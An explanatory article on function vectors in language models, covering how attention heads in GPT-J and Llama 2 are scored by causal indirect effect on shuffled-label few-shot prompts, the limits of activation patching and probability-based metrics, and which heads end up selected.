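# Function vectors: how a few attention heads carry a task in language models

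## Background: few-shot prompts, attention heads and causal tests

A function vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a language model's internal state, makes the model perform a particular task, such as giving the opposite of a word or translating it into French. Researchers extract the vector from the model, rather than training it, by averaging and summing the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and the method.

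When GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, receives ten pairs of opposites (good and bad, happy and sad, and so on) followed by "simple" and a blank, it fills in "difficult" if it has picked up the pattern. When it receives only "simple" in the same layout, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be an opposite, and GPT-J rarely gives one. But when Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector at the last position of such bare prompts, GPT-J produced the right opposite for about half of the words that it could handle with ten examples. They describe the vector as a trigger that sets off a procedure the model already has, rather than working out the opposite itself.

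### Prompts with and without examples

The prompt with ten pairs is a *few-shot prompt*, which gives several worked input-output examples of a task followed by a new input. The bare word is a *zero-shot prompt*, which has only the new input. Few-shot prompts work because large language models can pick up a task from the text of the prompt, an ability known as *in-context learning*. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives an example in which a model receives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and continues with "Yellow", although no instruction mentions colour.

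A few-shot prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Whatever the model picks up from the examples must therefore be in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the prompt, so that is where one would have to look for a representation of the task.

In-context learning has a second meaning in the literature. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the phrase to mean that models predict the later words of a long text better than the early ones. They measure this as the loss (the prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They don't have to choose a task to measure this, but they also can't isolate any one task. Work on function vectors uses the few-shot meaning, which Olsson and colleagues associate with Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on GPT-3.

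### What happens at the last token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a vector, and it updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at the last token of the prompt matters most here, because the model computes its prediction for the next token from that vector after the final layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. In Todd and colleagues' notation, layer $\ell$ changes the last token's vector like this:

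$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j \le J} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector as the previous layer left it, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$, and $J$ is the number of heads in the layer. Each layer only adds. If one substitutes the same equation for $h_{\ell-1}$, then for $h_{\ell-2}$, and so on down to the start, the result is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(m_k + \sum_{j \le J} a_{kj}\Big)$$

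The vector at any layer is the token's starting embedding plus everything the MLPs and heads have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream* and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers influence one another only by reading from it and adding to it. A component can delete earlier information only by adding the negative of that information.

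Attention heads are the only components that bring in information from other positions, while the MLP works on what is already in the last token's vector. In the antonym prompt, the ten examples are at earlier tokens, so anything they contribute to the answer must pass through attention heads at some point. Todd and colleagues therefore searched only among heads.

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the vector at each token by a matrix to get a *value vector* for that token. It then averages the value vectors using a set of weights, the *attention pattern*, which determine how much each earlier token counts. Finally, it multiplies the result by an output matrix. Measuring which tokens a head draws on therefore doesn't show what it moves from them, or vice versa.

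In the original description of the transformer, each head in a layer produces a short vector, and the layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues observe that this matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, without changing the result. Each block maps its head's vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long, to the full width of the residual stream, so every $a_{\ell j}$ has the same length as $h_\ell$ and is in the same space.

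A researcher can record the output of one head at the last token of a hundred antonym prompts and average the recordings. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each prompt, such as the word whose antonym is requested, and keeps what the prompts share, including both the task and the layout. The researcher can then sum the averages of several heads and add the total to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt. Later layers process this addition just as they process the output of a head.

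Summing head outputs across layers assumes that a direction has the same meaning in early and late layers, which is not guaranteed even though all layers share one vector space. Todd and colleagues justify the sum by citing Zhao and colleagues (2021), who observed that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes its behaviour little. This supports combining heads from nearby layers more strongly than combining heads from distant ones.

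### From correlation to intervention

Attention patterns alone are not enough to show which of GPT-J's 448 attention heads carry the task. A pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, so a head that puts most of its weight on the example outputs is a likely candidate. But the pattern doesn't show what the head moves from those tokens, or whether the answer depends on it. Todd and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace (2019), among others, for the point that attention weights alone do not fully explain what a model produces.

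One could also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the task from a head's output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, since the information may be present by coincidence without the model using it. It is also hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model had already encoded.

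Their alternative, *causal mediation analysis*, relies on intervention. Judea Pearl set out the idea in 2001 with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the illness. Part of the drug's effect is direct, and part runs through the aspirin, the *mediator*. Isolating the indirect part requires knowing how patients would fare without the drug but with as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. No trial can observe the same patient both ways. Vig and colleagues note that this is easy with a neural network, because a researcher can run the model on the same input repeatedly and set any internal value.

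Vig and colleagues treated the neurons and attention heads of language models, chiefly GPT-2, as mediators of gender bias. In their example, the next word after "The nurse said that" is "she" with a probability of 22.4% and "he" with a probability of 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse", set the neuron to the value it takes with "man", and measured how much the ratio of the two probabilities changed. In a parallel experiment on attention heads in the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects also differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. Both results are encouraging for a method that scores heads one at a time and then sums them, though they concern gender bias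 and not in-context learning.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mediation analysis to factual recall, with a procedure of three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle". The researcher stores every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
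3. In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

The *indirect effect* of the restored vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which is where function vectors come from.

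Researchers still use the three runs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses the indirect effect as a percentage of the total drop from the clean run to the corrupted run, so 0 means no recovery and 100 means full recovery. Meng and colleagues' two averages would give a score of about 47. The third run, in which one internal value replaces another, is an instance of *activation patching*.

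Experiments on function vectors corrupt the information about the task, usually by shuffling the labels in the prompt's examples. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to name a word's part of speech. The clean prompt is "tree:noun, run:verb, quickly:adverb, ire:". The corrupted prompt, called a *shuffled-label prompt*, is "tree:adverb, run:noun, quickly:verb, ire:". Both contain the same words in the same layout, but only the clean prompt's examples show the task. The experimenters store the output of every head at the last token of the clean prompt and patch these outputs into the corrupted run. If a head's output pushes the model back towards "noun", it contains information that helps the model do the task.

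The head's output could still carry the answer rather than the task, since both runs ask about the same word. Todd and colleagues avoid this by patching in the head's average output over many clean prompts with different query words, which is unlikely to carry the answer to any one question.

Shuffling the labels doesn't remove all information about the task. A reader of "tree:adverb, run:noun" can still see that the answers are parts of speech, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge that models can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. The test therefore gives a head little credit for information that the shuffled prompt already supplies. Patching heads one at a time can also miss heads that work only in combination. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the procedure as a supervised search. It requires tasks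 with known correct answers and a separate run of the model for every head on every prompt.

### Induction heads

When Todd and colleagues began their search, the best-known attention heads involved in in-context learning were *induction heads*, which complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

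In the small models where Elhage and colleagues first found induction heads, two heads in different layers work together. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The induction head can then attend to the token that came after the previous "cat" and copy it forward. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Random sequences contain no familiar phrase for the model to recall, so a head that passes this test must be applying a rule.

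Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational for large models. Later tests have supported some role for induction heads in few-shot prompts. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing induction heads hurts few-shot performance more than zero-shot performance, and that removing as few as 1% of them does substantial damage. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind, *concept-level* induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens and matter for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

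Literal copying cannot solve the antonym prompt if neither "simple" nor "difficult" occurs among the ten examples. Olsson and colleagues allow for a looser version, in which the head matches similar, not just identical, tokens, and they saw the same heads take part in more abstract behaviour. In the function-vector account, by contrast, certain heads bring a representation of the task to the last token, and later layers apply it to the new word.

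### Two papers in October 2023

Two groups reported such a representation: Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University, and Hendel and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Google. Their preprints appeared online on the same day, according to the project page of Todd and colleagues. Hendel and colleagues published their paper in the Findings of EMNLP in December 2023, and Todd and colleagues published the function vector paper at ICLR in 2024.

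Hendel and colleagues used the whole residual-stream vector at one layer. They gave the model a few examples, such as fruits and their colours, followed by a dummy query ("Plum") and an arrow, and stored the vector at the arrow after a chosen number of layers. They used a dummy query so that the vector would not depend on the real query. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the stored one. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. When the prompt's examples showed one task, such as giving the next letter, and the injected vector came from another, such as converting to upper case, the model mostly followed the vector.

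Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged the whole vector over many few-shot prompts and added the average to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, which worked to a degree. They then looked for a smaller and more effective representation within that average, and arrived at the sum of outputs from selected heads.

Hendel and colleagues called their version a *task vector*, a name Ilharco and colleagues had already given to a direction in a model's weights. Later authors tend to distinguish Hendel's task vectors from function vectors. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "function vector" for the sum over selected heads and "task vector" for a vector taken straight from the residual stream. Hendel's and Todd's findings support each other because they come from largely different models and different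 ways of extracting the vector. But Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the task vector forms, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described its emergence as poorly understood. Todd and colleagues' approach partly addresses this gap by tying the vector to particular heads.

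## How each attention head is scored

Todd and colleagues score every attention head in a model and build the function vector from the highest-scoring heads. To score a head, they take its typical output on prompts that show a task, substitute it for the head's output on a prompt whose examples no longer show the task, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

### The procedure

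1. For each task $t$, collect 100 clean prompts, $p_1^t$ to $p_{100}^t$, each with ten correct examples and a new input, the query. Use only prompts for which the model ranks the right answer first. Run the model on each prompt and store the output of every head at the last token. If $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$, the average over the 100 prompts is the head's *mean head output* for the task:

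   $$\bar{a}_h^t = \frac{a_h(p_1^t) + a_h(p_2^t) + \dots + a_h(p_{100}^t)}{100}$$

2. For each task, make 25 shuffled-label prompts, $s_1^t$ to $s_{25}^t$, which also have ten examples and a query.

3. Run the model on a shuffled-label prompt $s$ and note the probability of the right answer $y$. Then run it again, replacing the output of one head at the last token with that head's mean head output. The rise in probability is the head's *causal indirect effect* (CIE) on this prompt:

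   $$\mathrm{CIE}_h(s) = \Pr(y \mid s,\; a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h^t) - \Pr(y \mid s)$$

4. Average the head's CIEs over the 25 prompts of each task, and then over all $T$ tasks. The result is the head's *average indirect effect* (AIE):

   $$\mathrm{AIE}_h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{1}{25} \sum_{i=1}^{25} \mathrm{CIE}_h(s_i^t) \right)$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head in every layer, and rank the heads by AIE.

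In these formulas, $\Pr(y \mid s)$ is the probability the model gives the token $y$ after the prompt $s$, and the arrow marks the replacement. A CIE of 0.05 means the patch raised the probability of the right answer by five percentage points. A CIE is negative if the patch makes the right answer less likely. The highest AIE of any head in GPT-J is only about 0.053, so no head can restore the task alone, and Todd and colleagues need several heads to build a vector that works.

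The replacement inserts the head's average output on prompts whose examples show the task, and deletes its output on the current prompt, including any information about the query. If a head carries both the task and some detail of the query, the insertion raises its CIE and the deletion lowers it, so the CIE is the net effect of the two.

### Which tasks count, and what the search costs

Todd and colleagues score heads only on *abstractive* tasks, in which the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. They leave out *extractive* tasks, such as picking the last item from a list. The model must also be able to do the task, since a patch can hardly restore an ability that the model lacks. To check this, they require the model's accuracy with ten examples to exceed a majority-label baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the dataset.

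This condition is harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Their sentiment task has only two possible answers, "positive" and "negative", so the baseline is at least 50%. The antonym dataset has 2,398 word pairs and no dominant answer, so the baseline is close to zero and a model can pass while getting most antonyms wrong. They plot GPT-J's accuracy on 25 abstractive tasks, and 18 tasks met the condition.

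Most of the cost comes from step 3, because every patched run tests only one head on one prompt. For GPT-J, the number of patched runs is

$$448 \text{ heads} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 25 \text{ prompts} = 201{,}600$$

In GPT-J, the 18 tasks together need only 1,800 clean runs, because one run gives the outputs of all 448 heads. They also need 450 unpatched runs on shuffled-label prompts. Patching takes 11,200 runs for each task. The largest model that Todd and colleagues studied, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, has 5,120 heads, so one task takes 128,000 patched runs, and each run is slower.

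Researchers can reduce the computation that patching requires by approximating it or avoiding it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mention attribution patching as a fast approximation for large models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* avoids patching by ranking heads by how far their average output on a task lies from their average output on general text, which requires only recorded outputs.

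On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the rankings by deviation and by AIE shared five or six of their top ten heads. Ranking by deviation takes less compute and is promising, but that overlap is too small for it to replace the AIE. Subtracting general text turned out to be essential. Ranking heads by the raw size of their output selected heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task, and on the capital-city task the resulting vector had no effect at any strength.

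### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher compares two heads on two tasks, antonyms and capital cities, with two shuffled-label prompts for each task.

| | Antonyms, prompt 1 | Antonyms, prompt 2 | Capitals, prompt 1 | Capitals, prompt 2 | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Head B | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Head A has an average CIE of 0.05 on antonyms and 0.03 on capitals, for a mean of 0.04. Head B has 0.08 on antonyms and 0 on capitals, which also gives a mean of 0.04. The two heads get the same score, although only head A helps with both tasks.

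The AIE therefore doesn't distinguish a head that carries many tasks from one that carries a few tasks strongly. Including head B in the set would add its mean output for capitals to the capitals vector, with no measured benefit. A researcher who wanted only general heads could instead rank them by their lowest task average, which is 0.03 for head A and 0 for head B. Todd and colleagues handle this by also breaking the scores down by task, and they report that the high-scoring heads in GPT-J are fairly consistent across tasks. A head like B is therefore possible but doesn't seem typical.

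### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

Shuffling the labels in a capital-city prompt breaks the link between each country and its capital, but every input is still a country and every output is still a capital. Among queries that GPT-J could answer with ten correct examples, it still answered 39.1% correctly after shuffled labels, averaged over six tasks, compared with 5.5% when it saw the query alone. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%. Much of the benefit of examples thus comes from the layout and the range of possible answers, and the CIE measures little of what a head contributes to those.

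Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching finds the components that deal with the difference between two prompts. In their example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person, but not components that register that the answer should be a country. Clean and shuffled-label prompts differ in how inputs are paired with outputs, so the AIE identifies heads that depend on that pairing.

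This limits which heads Todd and colleagues select, but not what those heads output. A head that carries information about both the task and the layout will score well because of the task, and its layout information will also go into the function vector.

A purely random shuffle of ten outputs also leaves one example, on average, with its correct output. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids a related problem in models that process images as well as text. In its tasks, the model must identify which object stands in a given relation to another, such as above it or to its left. Each corrupted prompt contains one example of each of the four relations, so the examples don't favour any of them.

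Some later work corrupts the inputs instead of the labels. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) uses the same formulas for CIE and AIE, but changes the clean prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". This also breaks the pairing, but it replaces adjectives ("hot" and "big") with nouns ("house" and "eagle"). A head that responds to what kind of word the inputs are could therefore score high under this corruption, but it would score low under shuffled labels, which leave the inputs unchanged.

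The choice of corruption can change which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on a well-studied task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence about two people, say John and Mary, by predicting that John gives something to Mary. Earlier research had found three main heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of John, patching found at most one of the three. When they corrupted the first mention of John and the mention of Mary, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several corruptions. Opiełka and colleagues also average the AIE over several prompt formats and use fewer examples per prompt, so any difference between their heads and those of Todd and colleagues could have more than one cause.

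Zhang and Nanda's results support using shuffled labels. They compared swapping words for similar words with adding random noise to the embeddings, the method Meng and colleagues used for factual recall. On clean prompts, the heads that copy names gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring other important heads to their clean values no longer repaired the model's answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in training. A shuffled-label prompt contains wrong answers, but its words and layout are ordinary.

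### Testing one head at a time

Step 3 patches one head and leaves the other 447 as they are in the shuffled run, which can distort the scores if heads depend on each other. The direction of the distortion depends on which way the researcher patches.

Todd and colleagues put a clean output into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *denoising*. It tests whether the head's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite, *noising*, puts a corrupted output into a clean run and tests whether the head is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two can disagree with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C:

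- If C needs both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour. Denoising misses A and B, and noising finds them.
- If C needs only one of A and B, denoising A alone restores the behaviour. Noising A alone does nothing, because B is still working. Denoising finds A and B, and noising misses them.

The AIE should therefore be fairly good at finding redundant heads, since each can do the job alone, but worse at finding heads that work only in combination.

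Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two directions. Let $Y_{\text{clean}}$ and $Y_{\text{corr}}$ be the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. Let $Y_{\text{restore}}$ be its performance on the corrupted prompt with one clean head, and $Y_{\text{remove}}$ its performance on the clean prompt with one corrupted head. The effect from noising minus the effect from denoising is then

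$$(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{remove}}) - (Y_{\text{restore}} - Y_{\text{corr}}) = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{remove}} - Y_{\text{restore}} + Y_{\text{corr}}$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this the *interaction*. In the circuit that needs both A and B, the four terms for A are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1. In the circuit that needs only one of them, the terms are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is −1. If the interaction is zero, the head's effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the model is doing.

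They prove that the interaction grows with how much the change of prompt alters the head's output, how much it alters everything that bypasses the head, and how far the later layers depart from simple addition. They then measured how this affects the ranking of heads. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, between singular and plural, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt replaced all the names in the John-and-Mary sentence, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

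None of their five tasks uses few-shot prompts, so the size of the interaction for function vectors is unknown. Shuffling the labels keeps the same kinds of words, which should keep the two prompts similar, but it changes ten examples at once. Scoring the same heads in both directions could settle the question, but it would double the number of patched runs.

Denoising and noising have both missed heads in GPT-2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that denoising gives near-zero scores to some heads that detect repeated names in the John-and-Mary sentence, because those heads matter only while other heads are active. For the same task, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports three heads that show almost no effect when noising removes them one at a time, but that contribute noticeably in pairs.

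Denoising also credits a head for work done in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component has received clean input from every earlier layer. If an early head extracts information from the examples and a later head moves the result to the last token, the later head's mean output reflects the work of both. Patching that output alone can restore the answer, and the early head may get a low score. Todd and colleagues patch only at the last token, so a head that does its work at the example tokens gets no credit. The AIE therefore shows which heads deliver the task to the last token, but not which heads computed it.

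The scores of single heads may not add up to the effect of a group. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent MLP layers together typically had a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads hurt performance on the John-and-Mary sentences less than removing only the 26 heads known to take part in the task.

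Researchers can instead score sets of heads directly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with head outputs at the last token of the prompt, the same position Todd and colleagues use. Its method removes a candidate set of heads from one run and restores the same set in another, so the score includes interactions within the set. The paper compares this with ranking heads one by one and then testing the chosen group. But the two methods also optimise different quantities, and the paper cautions that its comparison doesn't prove searching over sets is better than ranking single heads.

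Two checks support the simpler score. Todd and colleagues use the AIE only to choose candidate heads, then sum the chosen heads' outputs and check whether the sum makes the model perform the task. A set of heads that needed some missing partner would fail this test. The chosen heads also turn out to be needed for few-shot performance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) removed heads by replacing each one's output with its average over a set of tasks. Across twelve models, removing high-AIE heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

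This removal test can underestimate how much a head normally does, because later heads sometimes take over part of its job when it is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Probabilities instead of logits

The CIE is a difference between two probabilities. A model computes an unbounded score for each token, the *logit*, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit for patching, because each component adds to the residual stream and so has a roughly additive effect on the logits. A component's effect on a probability depends heavily on the probability's starting value.

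Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and changes nothing else. A probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.7%, while a probability of 30% rises to about 76%. The same change in the logit therefore gives a CIE of 0.006 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Since the AIE averages raw CIEs, tasks where the right answer is already fairly likely under the shuffled prompt can dominate the ranking, and tasks where it is very unlikely barely count.

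Probability is also lopsided, because it can't fall below zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.03 on the shuffled prompt, the CIE can't go below −0.03 but can go as high as 0.97. Zhang and Nanda found this problem with a head known to hurt GPT-2's performance on the John-and-Mary sentence. The average probability of the right name on their corrupted prompts was 0.03, and the head's effect was −0.022, too close to the average effect for them to detect it. When they instead measured the difference between the two names' logits, the head stood out. They recommend this *logit difference* and generally advise against probability.

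For function vectors, missing a harmful head matters less than it might seem, because Todd and colleagues want only the heads with the highest scores. But because the CIE measures changes in probability, the average can overstate the effect of a head that helps in one task and hurts in another. For example, a head might add 1 to the logit of the right answer in one task and subtract 1 in another, with a starting probability of 0.03 in both. Its CIEs would be about 0.048 and −0.019, which average 0.014, while its average effect on the logit would be zero.

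Some attention heads do seem to oppose the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three small Pythia models on tasks in which the model has to infer a hidden rule from four examples and label a pair of numbers A or B. Wang measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which can fall as far as it can rise. Wang then sorted the heads that respond to the labels into *writers*, which support the right answer, and *cancellers*, which oppose it. Tests on new prompts confirmed the sorting. Disabling the writers lowered the measure in all six combinations of model and task, while disabling the cancellers raised it in all six and increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

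In one of the six cases the two groups almost exactly offset each other, and disabling both changed the average by about zero. A researcher who measured only the net effect would have concluded that these heads don't matter. Wang also found that the roles depend on the task, since one group of heads opposed the right answer on a rule task but supported it on an antonym task.

These results show that a single average across tasks can hide opposite effects, but they don't mean that the heads selected by Todd and colleagues include cancellers. Wang chose candidates by a different method, based on how directly each head's output favours the right label. The models were also small and not good at the tasks. In the best-documented gain, one model's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4% with only two possible answers.

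Switching the CIE to a logit difference would not be straightforward, however, because it requires a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one. Wang's tasks have one because there are only two labels, but a shuffled antonym prompt has no particular wrong answer. The logarithm of the right answer's probability could be used instead, since it needs no wrong answer and is much less sensitive to the starting point, though it becomes uninformative as the probability approaches 1. An advantage of using probability is that a patch that only damages the model would not raise the probability of the right answer, whereas it can raise the logit difference by making a wrong answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures and looking closely where they disagree.

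### The cutoff and the shared set

The ranking doesn't specify how many heads to take from the top. Todd and colleagues built vectors from different numbers of heads in GPT-J, added them to zero-shot prompts for the 18 tasks, and saw that for most tasks the gain in accuracy began to level off at around ten heads. Some tasks kept improving with more. They settled on ten and scaled the number roughly in proportion to the size of the model:

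| Model | Heads in the model | Heads selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The choice of ten heads is a judgement from a plot, and the scaling rule assumes that larger models spread a task over proportionally more heads. Work by Opiełka and colleagues on newer Llama and Qwen models makes the exact number less worrying. They found that most heads have an AIE of about zero and only a few have a clearly measurable effect, so a short list will capture most of the heads that have one. They also compared sets of 3 to 100 heads instead of relying on one size.

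Wang used statistics to replace part of the judgement in choosing heads. A head had to pass a significance test that corrects for the number of heads tested, and its effect had to reach at least 5% of the change produced by switching the rule in the prompt. Between 11 and 15 heads passed in each combination of model and task. Wang still had to choose the 5% threshold and the size of part of the initial list by hand. Statistical tests can distinguish a head's effect from noise, but they can't determine how large the effect must be for the head to belong in the vector.

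Todd and colleagues ranked the heads and chose the cutoff on the same 18 tasks, which could make the chosen set look better than it would on new tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* guards against this by randomly splitting 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, selecting heads on some and measuring the effect of removing those heads on the rest. Todd and colleagues' own results also ease this concern somewhat, because they chose the heads using only abstractive tasks, yet vectors from those heads also made GPT-J much better at extractive tasks.

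Todd and colleagues use the same set of heads for every task, and only the mean head outputs differ. Fu and colleagues choose a separate set for each visual relation, taking the heads that score highest on it. In the invented example, a researcher who needed one head per task would pick head B for antonyms and head A for capitals, so neither vector would contain a head that does nothing for its task. Scores for a single task are noisier because they use fewer prompts. With Todd and colleagues' numbers, each would use 25 prompts, compared with 450 for the AIE in GPT-J, so a head could be chosen through luck with a few prompts.

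The choice between one shared set of heads and a separate set for each task also affects what the experiment can show. Todd and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has a general mechanism for carrying tasks. A fixed set of heads that works across many tasks is evidence for one, whereas separate sets could work equally well even if every task had its own unrelated heads. For someone who only wants the strongest possible vector for one task, a separate set is the natural choice if there are enough prompts to score the heads reliably.

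## Which attention heads are selected

### The ten heads in GPT-J

Most of the ten GPT-J heads with the highest AIE are in the model's early-middle layers. Todd and colleagues name three of them in their text: 8-1, 12-10 and 24-6, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer. The strongest heads in the other models they tested are also mainly in the middle layers.

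The middle layers suit a head that carries a task to the last token, because earlier layers have to process the examples first and later layers have to apply the task to the query. GPT-J has 28 layers, so heads in layers 8 and 12 have enough layers before and after them. Few layers follow layer 24, so head 24-6 probably affects the answer more directly than the other two. Todd and colleagues usually inject GPT-J's vectors at layer 9, so head 24-6's contribution enters the residual stream 15 layers earlier than in an ordinary run. The assumption that a direction means the same thing in distant layers is weakest for a head like this one.

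No head has an AIE above about 0.053, so if the effects of the ten selected heads simply added up, they would raise the probability of the right answer by at most about 53 percentage points.

Much the same heads rank highest on most tasks, even though the tasks draw on different abilities. Naming a country's capital takes factual knowledge, for example, while forming a past tense takes grammar. If each task had its own route through the network, the ten heads with the highest averages across tasks would be a mix of heads specialized for different tasks.

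But the consistency was judged from plots, not by measuring overlap, so some heads could still matter much more for some tasks than for others. Todd and colleagues also extracted the vectors from prompts in a single question-and-answer layout, so the comparison covers different tasks but only one format.

### How many heads a vector needs

Todd and colleagues stopped at ten heads because, for most tasks, zero-shot accuracy begins to level off there as heads are added. The remaining heads may still carry information about the task. Accuracy counts an answer only if the right token ranks first, so it can stay level while that token's probability is still changing. An extra head may also repeat information that the first ten already supply. Accuracy on some tasks kept rising beyond ten heads, so a fixed cutoff gives those tasks a weaker vector than they could have had.

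The ten-head vector has little effect on four of the 18 tasks: lowercasing a word's first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and judging the sentiment of a film review. A flat curve for one of these tasks may only mean that the vector doesn't work, and it doesn't show how many heads would be enough.

Including more than ten heads would have helped tasks whose accuracy was still rising, but the added heads would have had smaller and smaller measured effects. Stopping at ten limits the vector to the heads with the largest effects in the causal test.

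### What the heads attend to

In Todd and colleagues' standard layout, each example takes two lines, such as "Q: good" and "A: bad", and the prompt ends with "A:" after the query, so the last token is a colon. At that token, the ten heads attend most strongly to the output word of each example, such as "bad". The pattern is the same in all the tasks that Todd and colleagues plotted, including plurals, past tenses and capital cities. They note that it fits an earlier finding by Lean Wang and colleagues that the label words in few-shot prompts are especially important.

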